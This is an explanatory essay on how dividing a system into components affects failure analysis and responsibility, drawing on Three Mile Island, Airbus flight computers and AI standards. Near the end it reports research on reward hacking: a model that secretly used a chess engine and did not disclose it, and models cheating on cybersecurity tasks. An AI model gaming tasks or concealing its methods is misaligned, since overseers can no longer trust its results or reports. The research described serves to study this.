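# Dividing a system into components, and what the division means for responsibility when AI fails

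## What are parts, units and subsystems?

Safety engineers, who try to prevent accidents in systems such as power stations, aircraft and medical devices, nearly always begin by dividing the system into pieces. They then ask how each piece could go wrong and how the effects would spread. Accident investigators make a similar division after an accident, and so do courts, though usually less openly. The division is partly a choice, so two competent engineers can divide the same power station differently. They may then disagree about how many things failed, and even about whether there was an accident at all. The same problem arises with artificial intelligence (AI), where it is often unclear which pieces of a larger product belong to "the AI".

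A *system* is a set of interacting components that someone considers together for some purpose. A *component* is any piece into which an analyst divides the system, such as a pump, a program, a person or a written procedure. A *decomposition* is one particular way of dividing the system. Components affect each other through *interfaces*, such as a pipe joint, a data cable or a dial that an operator reads. The *system boundary* separates what the analyst treats as the system from what the analyst treats as its environment. These terms apply at any scale, so the firm that makes a pump can treat it as a system, while the people running the plant treat it as one component among thousands.

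A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions in the environment. A reactor core without enough cooling water is a hazard, and whether it hurts anyone also depends on the wind and how many people live nearby. *Definitions*, a chapter of safety-engineering terms, defines harm broadly to include injury and death, damage to property and the environment, and any other loss that regulators or stakeholders consider detrimental.

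### Perrow's levels

The best-known terms for components of different sizes come from *Normal Accidents* (1984, new edition 1999), the American sociologist Charles Perrow's study of nuclear plants, chemical works, ships, aircraft and other dangerous technologies. *Book Review Normal Accidents*, a university course digest of the book, illustrates his four levels with a nuclear plant. The smallest pieces are *parts*, such as a valve or a meter. Parts that together perform one function make up a *unit*, such as a steam generator. Several units make up a *subsystem*. The secondary cooling subsystem, for instance, includes the steam generator, the pumps, the piping and the condensate polisher, which removes impurities from the water. The *system* is the whole plant, with perhaps one or two dozen subsystems.

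Perrow classifies events by the level the damage reaches. An event is an *incident* if the damage stays within a part or a unit, and an *accident* if it reaches a subsystem or the whole plant. An incident can still be expensive, since one broken unit may force the operators to shut the plant down.

He also sorts components by kind, under the acronym DEPOSE: design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and materials, and environment. This list cuts across the levels and is wider than most people would expect. Because a design counts as a component, it can be "the thing that failed" even when every piece of equipment works as its makers intended. The list also includes the environment, which is hard to square with the usual practice of drawing the system boundary to exclude it.

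People can be at any level of a system or outside it. In the digest's account of Perrow, a miner counts as a part, a reactor operator counts as a subsystem, and the population downwind of a reactor is outside the system.

### Three Mile Island

Perrow built the theory on one case, the accident of March 28, 1979 at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A primary loop of water carried heat from the core to the steam generator, where the heat turned water in a secondary loop into steam that drove the turbine.

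According to the course digest, the accident began when the pumps of the secondary loop stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked through seals in the condensate polisher and produced a false control signal. The turbine shut down, and the loop no longer removed heat from the core. Emergency pumps started, as they should have, but valves left shut after maintenance two days earlier blocked their flow. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that could have alerted the operators, who didn't discover the problem for eight minutes. The reactor had shut down automatically, which stopped the chain reaction but not the heat, because fission products keep decaying for days. Pressure in the primary loop rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it, then stuck open. A light on the control panel indicated that the valve had closed, because the light showed only that the command to close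 had been sent. Over the next 140 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of coolant escaped, roughly a third of the total.

Going by Perrow's own examples, in which valves and meters are parts, the failures fall out like this:

| Failure | Level | Kind of component |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary cooling pumps stop | Begins in a part (a seal) and disables a subsystem | Equipment |
| Emergency feedwater valves left shut | Parts | Procedures or operators |
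| Relief valve sticks open | Part | Equipment |
| Light shows the relief valve as closed | Part | Design |

The right-hand column is open to argument. An analyst could attribute the shut valves to whoever forgot to open them, to the procedure for checking valves after maintenance, or to the design of a panel on which a tag can cover a light. The indicator light may not have failed at all in the usual engineering sense, in which a *component failure* means that a component does not do what its specification requires. If the specification asked for a light that shows the command, then the light worked, and an analyst would count a failure only if "design" were on the list.

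All four failures occurred within thirteen seconds. Perrow writes in a later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, that three had happened before and that the staff could easily have handled any one alone. Together they misled the operators, who cut back the pumps forcing cold water into the core. Their instruments suggested that the pressurizer, a surge tank that controls pressure, was about to fill with water, which they had learned to avoid. More than half of the core melted.

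Perrow defines a *system accident* as "the unanticipated interaction of multiple failures". In a *component failure accident*, by contrast, one or more parts, units or subsystems fail in a sequence that people had foreseen. He gives two properties of a system that make system accidents likely.

*Interactive complexity* is the tendency of failures to affect each other in unplanned ways that people cannot see, or cannot understand at the time. Perrow calls it "a characteristic of a system, not a part or an operator". Three Mile Island had no gauge for the reactor's coolant level, so the operators inferred it from the pressurizer, and that inference failed when the relief valve stuck. Interactive complexity is a matter of degree. Even the most complex systems consist mostly of *linear* interactions, which are expected or at least visible. According to the digest, perhaps 90 percent of interactions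 are linear in a vulnerable system, compared with 99 percent in a safe one.

*Tight coupling* means that trouble spreads fast and leaves no room to improvise. Processes cannot be delayed, steps must come in a fixed order, there is only one way to reach the goal, and there is little slack in supplies or staff. A reactor core that keeps producing heat after shutdown is close to the extreme. Perrow treats coupling and complexity as separate properties. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, and a university is complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can usually take over a class.

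### What hangs on the lines

Perrow conceded that one could "argue interminably over the dividing line between part, unit, and subsystem". *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes this passage when adapting his ideas to AI.

The argument would matter because the line between units and subsystems determines whether an event is an incident or an accident. If several tubes in a steam generator crack and the damage goes no further, Perrow would call it an incident, because he counts the steam generator as a unit. An engineer might reasonably describe the same generator as a steam-raising subsystem, with the tube bundle, the shell and the water-level controls as its units. The event would then be an accident, even though the cracks and the repair cost are the same.

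The choice of which components count as units and which as subsystems affects the accident statistics. By Perrow's estimate, American nuclear operators filed roughly 3,000 event reports a year, of which 90 percent described incidents and 10 percent accidents, and between 5 and 10 percent of the accidents were system accidents. That makes about 300 accidents a year, including 15 to 30 system accidents. An analyst who reclassified a few common units as subsystems would raise the number of accidents even though nothing had changed at any plant. The problem is worst, and does the most harm, with safety devices such as backup pumps and valves, because they often sit at the boundary between units and subsystems, as the digest points out.

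People who count failures professionally write down where each component begins and ends. *System and Component Descriptions, Boundaries, and Failure Modes*, which the Idaho National Laboratory prepared for failure data collected by the US nuclear regulator, gives a definition and a boundary for each component it covers. This makes the counts comparable, but the boundaries are still conventions. Perrow would class much of what the document calls a "system", such as the equipment for relieving pressure in the reactor coolant, as a subsystem at most.

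The system's outer boundary is just as movable. Eighteen months before Three Mile Island, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the cooling water. Perrow recounts in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that the plant was running at about nine percent of capacity and the staff found the fault before the core was damaged. An engineer from Babcock and Wilcox, which had built both reactors, investigated and wrote a memo proposing a warning to every plant with the same equipment. The memo went back and forth between departments for months, and the company sent it out only after Three Mile Island.

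If the system is the plant, that memo belongs to the environment, and the operators simply lacked information. If the system also includes the builder and the regulator, a procedure for passing on warnings failed long before any valve did. Perrow criticised the President's Commission, which investigated the accident, for in effect choosing the narrower boundary, so that the utility was reprimanded and the rest of the industry was overlooked.

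### Is the vocabulary too loose?

Andrew Hopkins, a critic of Perrow at the Australian National University, thinks the problem is more serious than imprecise boundaries. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, he objects that the concepts are "ill-defined", which makes it seriously unclear what the theory covers, and that it covers only a very small category of accidents anyway. Perrow more or less grants the second point. In his encyclopedia article, he says that Chernobyl, Bhopal, the space shuttle *Challenger* and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill were not truly system accidents.

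Some engineers share the complaint about definitions. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, who favour their own method based on systems theory, say that Perrow describes complexity through a long list of examples and never defines coupling. They also doubt some of his classifications. For example, he classes space missions as tightly coupled, although spacecraft designers favour loose coupling. They quote a footnote in which Perrow admits that he may have judged how tightly coupled an industry was partly from a rough idea of how often it had system accidents, which would make the theory circular.

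They also apply the accident rule literally. As they restate it, an accident must damage more than one unit and disrupt the system's output, so an event that killed hundreds of bystanders but left the plant intact would not qualify. This is slightly unfair, since Perrow, according to the digest, includes damage to people. But he also requires an effect on the working of the system, and people downwind are outside the system, so his rule still has the odd result of excluding such an event.

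Their most damaging criticism is that a system accident differs from a component failure accident only in whether somebody could anticipate it. This is hard to settle even for Three Mile Island. In 1977 an engineer at another utility, the Tennessee Valley Authority, wrote a report describing almost exactly how such an accident would unfold, including the misleading pressurizer and the operators' reaction to it. The regulator had the report by that November, and Babcock and Wilcox, the reactor's builder, had it the following April. Perrow recounts this himself and calls the report "remarkably prescient". Three Mile Island therefore counts as "unanticipated" only if we consider just the knowledge of the operators in the control room, which is again a decision about where to draw a boundary.

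Perrow's account still has much in its favour. The lines between his levels are vague in the middle but clear at the ends, since nobody thinks a valve is a subsystem, and a half-melted core is an accident under any decomposition. His central claim doesn't depend on sharp levels either. Several small failures combined at Three Mile Island in a way that baffled the people on the spot, and that is true whether a pump counts as a part or a unit. Despite their objections, Leveson and colleagues call his identification of complexity and coupling as marks of risky design "substantial and important". But his vocabulary doesn't settle borderline cases, and the closely related term *interaction failure* has the same weakness. Engineers use it when a system fails although none of its listed components has failed. Ladkin, a specialist in the safety of computer-based systems, has argued that whether a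 failure counts as an interaction failure depends on which subsystems the analyst has picked out.

### Three kinds of responsibility

Two months after the accident, Babcock and Wilcox told the press that one piece of equipment, the relief valve, had failed, and that the plant had planned ways of coping with that. The company said the actual cause was that the operators had not followed correct procedures. Perrow answered that there had been several equipment failures and a major design error, and that the operators had done what at least some experts had recommended. The two sides described the same events but listed different components, which affected whom one could hold responsible.

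"Responsible" has at least three meanings. *Causal responsibility* is having brought an outcome about. The operators had some of it on either account, because cutting back the cooling water made matters worse. *Moral responsibility* is deserving blame, and the operators seem to deserve much less of it, since they acted on their training and on instruments that misled them. *Legal responsibility* is owing a remedy in law. Perrow thought owners had legal responsibility in mind when they chose a label for an accident. A freak event, or "unique" accident, carries no liability. A "discrete" accident, with one failed device or one careless operator, carries a limited amount, along with the comforting suggestion that someone can fix the fault. Accepting that the whole system was prone to such accidents would be, in his words, "an admission of liability".

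When an AI is one of the components, the answer to the causal question depends on whether the analyst lists the trained model, its input data and the person supervising it separately or as one piece. For the moral question, it matters whether the list includes the people who chose, tested and deployed the model, since blaming the software itself achieves little. In law, the pieces often belong to different parties (Williams and Yampolskiy mention the AI's owner, operator, manufacturer and designer), so the boundaries between components can determine who pays.

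## Is there one correct way to divide a system?

Perrow's levels leave it unclear where one component ends and the next begins. More fundamentally, there may be no correct division, as Ladkin (1999) argues in a report on classifying the causes of aircraft accidents. People identify components by causal chain, by provenance or by habit, and these methods produce different lists.

The causal-chain method starts from something the aircraft was supposed to do. On February 16, 1998, a China Airlines Airbus A300 crashed on its approach to Taipei after straying from the correct altitudes. An investigator could define an "altitude control system" as whatever controls altitude by pitching the nose up or down, and then trace what belongs to it. The chain runs from the pressure sensors through the air data computers and cockpit displays to the pilot's eyes, optic nerve and brain. It continues through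 the pilot's hand to the control stick and the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that change the pitch. Part of the autopilot also belongs to the chain, but only while the autopilot is engaged. Quite possibly, nobody thought of this collection as a component when Airbus built the aircraft.

An analyst can divide a system by where its parts came from. Hardware comes from manufacturers, software from programmers and pilots from flight schools. This division puts parts of the altitude control system in different groups, but it makes sense for someone looking for mistakes in development, since each organisation made its own.

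People also divide systems by habit, which gives a third list of components. They have treated pilot and aircraft as a single entity since the beginning of aviation. Yet there is no common word for the system made up of the radios and the voices and hearing of the pilot and controller, although misunderstandings over the radio can be disastrous. Habit can also lead to bad reasoning. Because a computer consists of hardware and software, some engineers assume that one of them must be at fault when it fails. Ladkin objects that the design or the requirements may be wrong while hardware and software both work as intended.

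Whichever method we use, the components overlap. A flight management computer is a digital device, an electrical device and a box that can break, and it also contains procedures, in the form of navigation charts. Ladkin sees no reason to expect a hierarchy in which every component belongs to exactly one larger component.

### The elevators of an A320

The components of a system can also change during a flight. The Airbus A320 has seven flight control computers: two Elevator Aileron Computers (ELACs), three Spoiler Elevator Computers (SECs) and two Flight Augmentation Computers. The ailerons are surfaces on the wings that roll the aircraft, and the spoilers are panels on the wings that reduce lift. Each control surface has several actuators under the control of different computers, as Sommerville (2004) explains in a software engineering case study, so the loss of one computer does not mean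 the loss of the surface. In Ladkin's description, the system that controls the elevators has these components:

| Condition | Components controlling the elevators |
|---|---|
| Everything works | ELACs 1 and 2, SECs 1 and 2, blue and green hydraulics |
| ELAC 1 fails physically | ELAC 2, SECs 1 and 2, blue and green hydraulics |
| Only the aileron software in ELAC 1 fails | ELACs 1 and 2, SECs 1 and 2, blue and green hydraulics |
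| The blue hydraulics fail | ELAC 2, SEC 2, green hydraulics |
| Both ELACs fail | SECs 1 and 2, blue and green hydraulics |

When only the aileron software fails, ELAC 1 is no longer part of the system that controls the ailerons, but it is still part of the one that controls the elevators. If both ELACs fail, the pilots can still control roll, pitch and yaw, so the flight control system as a whole has not failed. But the electrical flight control system, which is part of it, has lost some of its function.

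Airbus (2022) describes a real case in which both ELACs developed faults. On several successive flights, the crew of an A320 saw a warning of a pitch fault in ELAC 1. Maintenance staff could not reproduce the fault on the ground, so each time they reset the computer and released the aircraft without further troubleshooting. ELAC 2 then had a pitch fault too, and the aircraft reverted from its normal flight control law to a backup mode. An analyst who lists only equipment would count two faulty computers, while one who also lists procedures might add the repeated resets, which left the first fault in place until the second occurred.

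Even a pilot can be divided into components. If a pilot misses a warning on the instruments because of a heart attack, then in Ladkin's terms, one part of the pilot has failed and disabled another. The parts can also compensate for each other, as when a rush of adrenaline keeps a tired pilot alert during landing. The label "pilot error" would hide these interactions, and would seem unfair to the pilot who had the heart attack. Ladkin takes no position on whether any component stays whole under every reasonable division.

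### Lamport's boxes

Connections between components cause a different problem, which Ladkin illustrates with an example from the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. Two boxes each have an input wire and an output wire. Each box outputs a zero if it receives a zero, and otherwise outputs nothing. Each box's output wire connects to the other box's input wire.

Suppose the first box outputs a zero. The second box receives it and sends a zero back to the first box, so both boxes follow the rule. If the first box instead outputs nothing, the second box receives nothing and outputs nothing, and again both boxes follow the rule. One wire can't carry a zero while the other carries nothing, because one of the boxes would be breaking the rule. So either both wires carry zeros or neither does, and the rules for the boxes don't determine which.

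Ladkin concludes that the system has a third component, the interface. To prove this, Ladkin rewires the boxes, joining input to input and output to output. Neither box can now receive anything, so the system does nothing. If the two boxes alone made up the first system, they would also make up the second, and two systems that behave differently would be the same system. A complete list of components must therefore include the connections.

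Ladkin calls a system the *mereological sum* of its components, meaning what we get by putting them all together. Mereology is the study of parts and wholes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mereology* (2003) traces back to the Presocratics. A cake is the sum of its two halves, but also of its four quarters, so a system can have more than one complete list of components.

An investigator who lists only the boxes cannot tell the two systems apart, because the list leaves out the wiring. This is true even if we call the wiring an arrangement of the boxes rather than an extra thing, which is fair in ordinary language. Even with the interface listed, we would need to know more to settle whether the zeros flow, such as the state in which the system started.

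In *Conjoining Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport (1995) describe two processes that repeatedly copy each other's value, with both values starting at 0. Each process meets the requirement that its value is always 0 as long as the other's is. Together, these requirements guarantee that both values stay at 0, because whichever changed first would do so while the other was still 0, violating its requirement. Each process also meets the requirement that its value is eventually 1 if the other's is. But these requirements don't guarantee that either value ever reaches 1, since both can stay at 0 forever without violating them. If a designer wanted both values to reach 1, the system would fail even though both components met their specifications.

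### Component failure or interaction failure?

Something similar could happen in an A320. Ladkin imagines a fault in communication that leaves ELAC 1 waiting for a message from ELAC 2 while ELAC 2 waits for a message from ELAC 1. Neither sends anything, so they wait forever, which computer scientists call a *deadlock*. What failed depends on how the analyst lists the components:

| Components listed | What failed | Type of failure |
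|---|---|---|
| ELAC 1 and ELAC 2 | Neither | Interaction failure |
| The pair of ELACs, as one component | The pair | Component failure |
| ELAC 1, ELAC 2 and the interface between them | The interface | Component failure |

Ladkin's main result is that an interaction failure on one list of components can be a component failure on another. Every row describes the same aircraft, and the remedy is also the same, perhaps a limit on how long each computer waits. But the choice of row affects whom an investigator would hold responsible. An investigator using the first row could have nobody to name, while one using the third would look to whoever designed the communication between the computers.

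The same thing happens with real accidents. On September 14, 1993, an A320 landed at Warsaw in bad weather. To prevent reverse thrust in the air, its computers blocked the thrust reversers until landing-gear sensors detected enough weight on the wheels. The reversers and speedbrakes did not deploy until nine seconds after touchdown, and the wheel brakes began working four seconds later. The aircraft ran off the runway, hit an earth bank and burned, but most people on board survived.

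Sommerville attributes the accident to the specification. Ladkin counts the specification as a component, so on that view one component was at fault. If the components are only hardware, software and crew, perhaps nothing failed. But Ladkin calls the interlock an *infelicity* rather than an error, because it helps in some circumstances and does harm in others. A similar one might have saved a Lauda Air Boeing 767 that crashed in Thailand in 1991 after a thrust reverser deployed in flight.

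*Processes are in the Eye of the Beholder* (Lamport, 1994) gives a reason to doubt that only one of these lists is correct. Its example is a ring buffer, a row of storage slots that a program fills and empties in rotation, so that values leave in the order they arrived. We can describe it as two processes, a receiver that puts values into the slots and a sender that takes them out, or as one process per slot, each handling its own input and output when its turn comes. Lamport proves the two descriptions equivalent, and compares the difference between two processes and four to the difference between 2 + 2 and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1.

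Suppose a buffer has four slots and the third garbles whatever it holds. An analyst who divides the buffer into slots will find one faulty component and three good ones. One who divides it into a receiver and a sender will find that every fourth value comes out wrong, but may have trouble saying which of the two is at fault.

*Equivalence Is In The Eye Of The Beholder* (Gurevich and Huggins, 1997) replies that the two programs are equivalent in some senses but not in others. They produce the same output in the same time. But the receiver and the sender count every value they have handled, so their counters could eventually outgrow the computer's memory, while the slot processes need only single bits. The processes also share different amounts of memory. With four slots, the two-process version shares six memory locations and the slot version shares eight, which would be a disadvantage on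 a machine where sharing memory takes many resources. A programmer would therefore have reasons to prefer one division, even though both describe a buffer that does the same job.

### Why some divisions are better

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) gives the best-known argument that some divisions are better than others. In many systems, components interact strongly within groups and weakly between them. Simon calls such a system *nearly decomposable* if the weak interactions are not negligible. Each group then behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run the others affect it only through their aggregate behavior.

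Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Here is a small version with invented numbers, in which rooms A and B have two cubicles each. Each entry is the rate at which heat flow between two cubicles changes a cubicle's temperature, in degrees per hour for each degree of difference between them.

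| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| **A2** | 1 | – | 0 | 0.01 |
| **B1** | 0.01 | 0 | – | 1 |
| **B2** | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | – |

Suppose A1, A2, B1 and B2 start at 30, 20, 14 and 6 degrees. After five hours, both cubicles in room A are at about 24.3 degrees and both in room B are at about 10.7. Each room is close to the average of its own starting temperatures because the other room has had little effect on it. From then on, one thermometer per room is enough. After ten days, the rooms differ by only about a tenth of a degree.

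Now suppose a builder knocks a large hole in the wall between A2 and B2, which raises the rate between them from 0.01 to 1. After five hours, all four cubicles are within a degree of each other. The rooms no longer settle at their own temperatures first, so they are no longer useful components for this purpose. Grouping the cubicles differently doesn't help, because strong links now run from A1 to A2 to B2 to B1, and any division into groups cuts at least one of them.

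Near-decomposability helps an investigator, because a fault in one group will at first show up mainly in that group. It is also a fact about the system, since describing the system differently doesn't change how strongly its parts interact. But the analyst chooses how weak the links between groups must be for a system to qualify, as Simon recognises. Very few conceivable systems have the property, and a stricter threshold leaves fewer still, but Simon thinks the property is common in nature.

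Even Simon's own examples have exceptions. Most industries in an economy interact strongly with only a few others, but consumption is strongly linked to nearly all of them, so Simon has to treat it as a special case. He also warns that complex systems without a hierarchy might largely escape our observation and understanding. If so, nearly decomposable systems may seem common partly because they are the ones we can understand. Man-made systems need not be nearly decomposable either. The scientist Konrad Hinsen argues on his blog that the architecture Simon described is uncommon in today's software. Machine learning can also entangle components that engineers designed as separate.

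### When good divisions disagree

The matrix above describes only heat. A matrix of the same building's electrical wiring might group A2 with B2 and leave A1 and B1 each on its own circuit. Both matrices could be accurate and nearly decomposable, yet group the cubicles differently.

In *Complexity and Organization*, the philosopher of biology William Wimsatt (1974) distinguishes systems whose boundaries stay largely the same however they are divided from systems whose boundaries change. Geologists can divide a piece of granite by chemical composition, density or electrical conductivity, and the boundaries largely coincide because each mineral grain differs from its neighbours in all these ways. Biologists can divide a fruit fly by organs, cell types, biochemical reactions or physiological functions, and the boundaries do not coincide. Wimsatt calls the fly *descriptively complex*. It is also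 *interactionally complex* if strong causal links cross the boundaries between components, so nobody can predict its behaviour from one set of divisions alone. Wimsatt later related this work to the ecologist Richard Levins's remark about systems whose subsystems "have evolved together and are not even obviously separable".

In *Parts as proxies*, an article on complexity in organisms, Daniel McShea gives the example of the fight-or-flight response, which seems to be spread through much of the body, so it would be a mistake to look for the organ responsible for it. Simon's difficulty is that the links between groups may be too strong. Wimsatt raises a worse one, because there may be several reasonable groupings and no neutral way to choose among them.

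Software designers do have to choose, and the computer scientist David Parnas gave them a criterion in 1972. His example was a small indexing program that reads lines of text, produces every version of each line that results from moving words from the front to the end, and prints all the versions in alphabetical order. The obvious design has one module for each step: input, shifting, sorting and output. Parnas preferred a design in which each module hides one design decision from the others. Only one module depends on how the computer stores the lines, and the others can reach the text only through that module's functions. If the programmers later decide to store the lines differently, they have to change only that module, whereas in the obvious design they would have to change nearly every module.

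Parnas pointed out that the two designs could produce identical programs once assembled, even though they differed in how they divided the work among programmers and in what each programmer had to know. His criterion is therefore an excellent guide for people who expect to revise a program, but it is less obviously useful to someone investigating a crash, since the finished program might be the same under either design. However, modules that match work assignments make it easier to find out who wrote the faulty code.

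A division that is good for building software can be poor for proving that the software works. Lamport (1998), in *Composition*, compares proving properties of a program component by component to calculating whether a bridge will stand by dividing it into smaller bridges. Engineers break their calculations into steps, but the steps need not correspond to pieces of the bridge. *Component and Interface Refinement in Closed-System Specifications* (1999) goes further and calls it strange to divide a system into components before specifying what they should do together.

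### How facts limit the choice

The best division depends on its purpose, but not just any list of components will do. Ladkin compares the choice to picking two positive whole numbers that add up to 30. We can pick 1 and 29 or 5 and 25, but adding either pair to 70 gives 100.

Ladkin also proposes a test for whether a list of components is complete. When a system fails, either a component has failed or the specification was wrong. If an investigator can show that neither happened, something is missing from the list.

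Suppose an investigator lists the components of the A320's spoiler system but forgets the three SECs, which control it. All three contain the same software error, and one day it stops the spoilers from deploying when they should. The investigator checks the panels, the hydraulics and the landing gear sensors, and all of them work. The specification isn't at fault either, because it covers this situation and requires the spoilers to deploy. Since the system failed to meet its specification even though every listed component worked, a component missing from the list must have failed.

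This test constrains how a system can be divided, because a fact about the spoilers shows that an analyst's list is wrong. If a system fails even though every component on the list works and the specification is right, then by this test the list is incomplete. The deadlocked ELACs would show that the analyst should have listed the interface. On a complete list, every interaction failure would count as a failure of an interface or some other component that people tend to overlook.

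More than one list can pass the test, however. An analyst could deal with the deadlock by adding the interface or by treating the two ELACs as one component, and both lists would pass. A list containing only "the aircraft" would also pass, because it covers every failure, but it wouldn't help anyone locate one. The test can rule out a list that leaves something out, but choosing among the remaining lists requires a purpose. Someone who wants to improve the aircraft can reasonably treat the pilot as one component, while a specialist in aviation medicine will want to divide the pilot further.

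Causal explanations of accidents also depend on both the analyst's choices and the facts. *Definitions and Terminology* describes a graph that links each event or state to the factors without which it would not have occurred. The analyst needs one rule for selecting possible factors and another for when to stop looking for earlier ones. Different rules produce different graphs, so an accident has no unique causal graph. But each link is a claim about what would have happened without that factor, and it can be false whichever rules the analyst chose.

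Engineers can sometimes fix a system without agreeing on why it failed, as the case of the Boeing 737's rudder shows. Two 737s crashed, in 1991 and 1994, after a sudden loss of control, and the pilots of a third recovered from a similar upset in 1996. In 1999 the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the rudder had most likely moved in the opposite direction to the one commanded, because a hydraulic valve had jammed. Some people in the industry doubted that the evidence supported such a definite conclusion. But laboratory tests had shown that the rudder system could fail in several ways, and engineers could redesign it to prevent those failures, whatever had caused the crashes.

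## Where does the AI component end?

A flight control computer is a box that an investigator can unplug, but an AI has no such clear boundary. When a company blames "the AI" for a mistake, it may mean a file of numbers or a whole service with staff behind it. An *AI model* is a trained function, such as a neural network with its *weights*, the numbers adjusted during training. An *AI system* is a model together with the software, data and interfaces that make it usable. Sources differ on what else an AI system includes.

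### Six boundaries around one refund

Suppose an online shop uses a language model to answer its customers. In March the shop cuts its time limit for refunds from 60 days to 30 and adds a new policy page to the documents that the software searches, but the old page stays there. In May a customer asks for $300 back on a coat bought 45 days earlier. The software retrieves the old page and gives it to the model. The model approves the refund, an employee confirms it, and the shop pays money it didn't owe.

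An analyst could draw the boundary of "the AI" in at least six places, each of which encloses the one before:

| Boundary | What it adds | What has failed inside it |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | The trained network alone | Nothing, since approval was correct under the old page |
| The model with its prompt and settings | The shop's standing instructions, and settings such as how random the answers are | Nothing, if the instruction was to apply whatever policy the software supplies |
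| The model with filters | Checks for abusive language and for refunds above $500 | Nothing, since both checks did their job |
| The application | Search software, stored documents and the payment tool | The application, which paid a refund that the current policy rules out |
| The application with its operator | The employee and the approval screen | The human check as well, or the screen, which showed a summary but not the page's date |
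| The organisation | The people who build and update the service | The updating procedure as well, since nobody had the job of removing old pages |

At the three narrowest boundaries, the outdated page is a bad input from the environment. At the fourth, it is inside the system, and the type of failure depends on which components the analyst lists. If the search software's specification was to find the passage most relevant to the question, it worked, because the old page was about refunds. An analyst who lists the search software, the documents, the model and the payment tool might find that each met its specification, and call this an interaction failure. If the analyst also lists "keeping the documents current", it becomes a component failure, much as the deadlock between two flight computers did once Ladkin listed the interface.

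The second boundary is also ambiguous. A language model receives a single stretch of text, so the old policy page was part of its prompt by the time it made the decision. The outdated page falls inside the boundary if "the prompt" means everything the model receives, but outside it if the term covers only the shop's standing instructions.

The weights would be relevant again if the old page had included the words "valid until 28 February". A careful employee would have noticed the date, and so would a good model. A model that ignored it would have made a mistake wherever we drew the boundary.

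The shop can investigate some of this without choosing a boundary. It can rerun the conversation with the current page, then with the old page and a different model, and record which change prevents the refund. If both do, the old page and the original model are both causes of the refund, and the boundary determines only which of them the shop calls "the AI".

### Why machine learning resists clean division

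The weights aren't blamed in the table, partly because they had so few requirements to violate. Nobody has a specification that settles what a language model should output for every possible input, and engineers often use machine learning because they can't write one.

In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra model that a chess game would test its ability to play, and left a strong chess engine within reach. The model used the engine in all 20 runs, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned this in its final output. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out by its own reasoning, it used the engine in none of five runs, and lost. Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. Whether the first 20 runs were failures therefore depends on where the AI ends,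 which the original prompt left open, although the model's failure to mention the engine is harder to excuse.

A precise specification can also be the wrong one. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that American healthcare providers used to allocate care to high-risk patients. Its developers used the cost of each patient's past care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Black patients spend far less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. A model like this can predict costs perfectly and still do harm. The mistake was the choice of what to predict, which is outside the first five boundaries but inside the sixth.

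Training makes it hard to say where a fault is, or whose it is. If a program has a faulty line, an investigator can usually find the line and the person who wrote it. But a model's behaviour comes from huge amounts of data and is spread over its weights. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, traces a model's judgment to the people who produced its data, ranked its outputs and wrote its guiding principles, but notes that training transforms what they put in, sometimes into behaviour none of them anticipated. So even a complete list of contributors may not include anyone who made the mistake.

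Researchers have tried to create the missing division. Developers often train models by rewarding successful attempts at a task, and some models learn *reward hacking*, which means cheating to score well without doing the task as intended. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, used an automated monitor to detect cheating during training. When it flagged an attempt, they confined what the model learned from that attempt to a designated set of parameters, which they deleted after training. This could prevent cheating, including kinds that the monitor had missed. They tested only small models and simple monitors, but the result suggests that engineers can sometimes confine an unwanted behavior to one part of a model when it would not otherwise be confined.

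The pieces of a machine-learning system also depend on each other. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley and colleagues at Google, is the classic account of this and uses the slogan "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose a model estimates delivery times from a traffic report, a warehouse report and the average of past deliveries. If the errors of the three sources are independent, the best weight for each is proportional to one divided by the variance of its errors. With equal variances, each source gets a weight of 1/3. Now suppose engineers improve the traffic report so that its error variance falls to a quarter. After retraining, the weights are 2/3 for traffic, 1/6 for the warehouse and 1/6 for the average. A fault in the warehouse report now shifts the estimate half as much as before, although nobody changed that report.

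The online shop avoids this problem, because editing a document doesn't change the weights of a language model. But the effect of one component still depends on the others. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the same cybersecurity tasks with three different prompts, two of which told them not to cheat. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% with the ordinary prompt to 8.5% with the strictest one. Yet the instructions increased cheating in four of the models, so no single number can describe the effect of the prompt on every model.

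### What technical standards count as AI

ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), the international standard for AI vocabulary, defines an AI component as a functional element that constructs an AI system. Taken literally, the definition covers the shop's search software and refund filter as well as the model. It gives engineers a common term but doesn't help them decide where to divide a system.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses a more definite unit, the *AI/ML constituent*. In the second issue of its guidance on machine learning (2024), EASA defines this as a bounded set of hardware or software items that engineers group together for integration, at least one of which must contain a machine-learning model. The constituent can therefore include ordinary software that prepares the model's input, but not the pilot. It is larger than a model but smaller than the subsystem whose functions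 it helps to perform. Engineers still choose its exact extent when they group the items.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers *AI elements* in road vehicles, which are assessed by their effect on the behaviour of the whole vehicle. It includes systematic errors and random hardware errors, both already familiar to car engineers, and adds *output insufficiencies*, where an AI element's output isn't good enough. This partly addresses the lack of a full specification, since a pedestrian detector can be insufficient even if nobody can name a requirement it broke. The document also covers interactions with AI elements outside the vehicle if they can affect the vehicle's safety.

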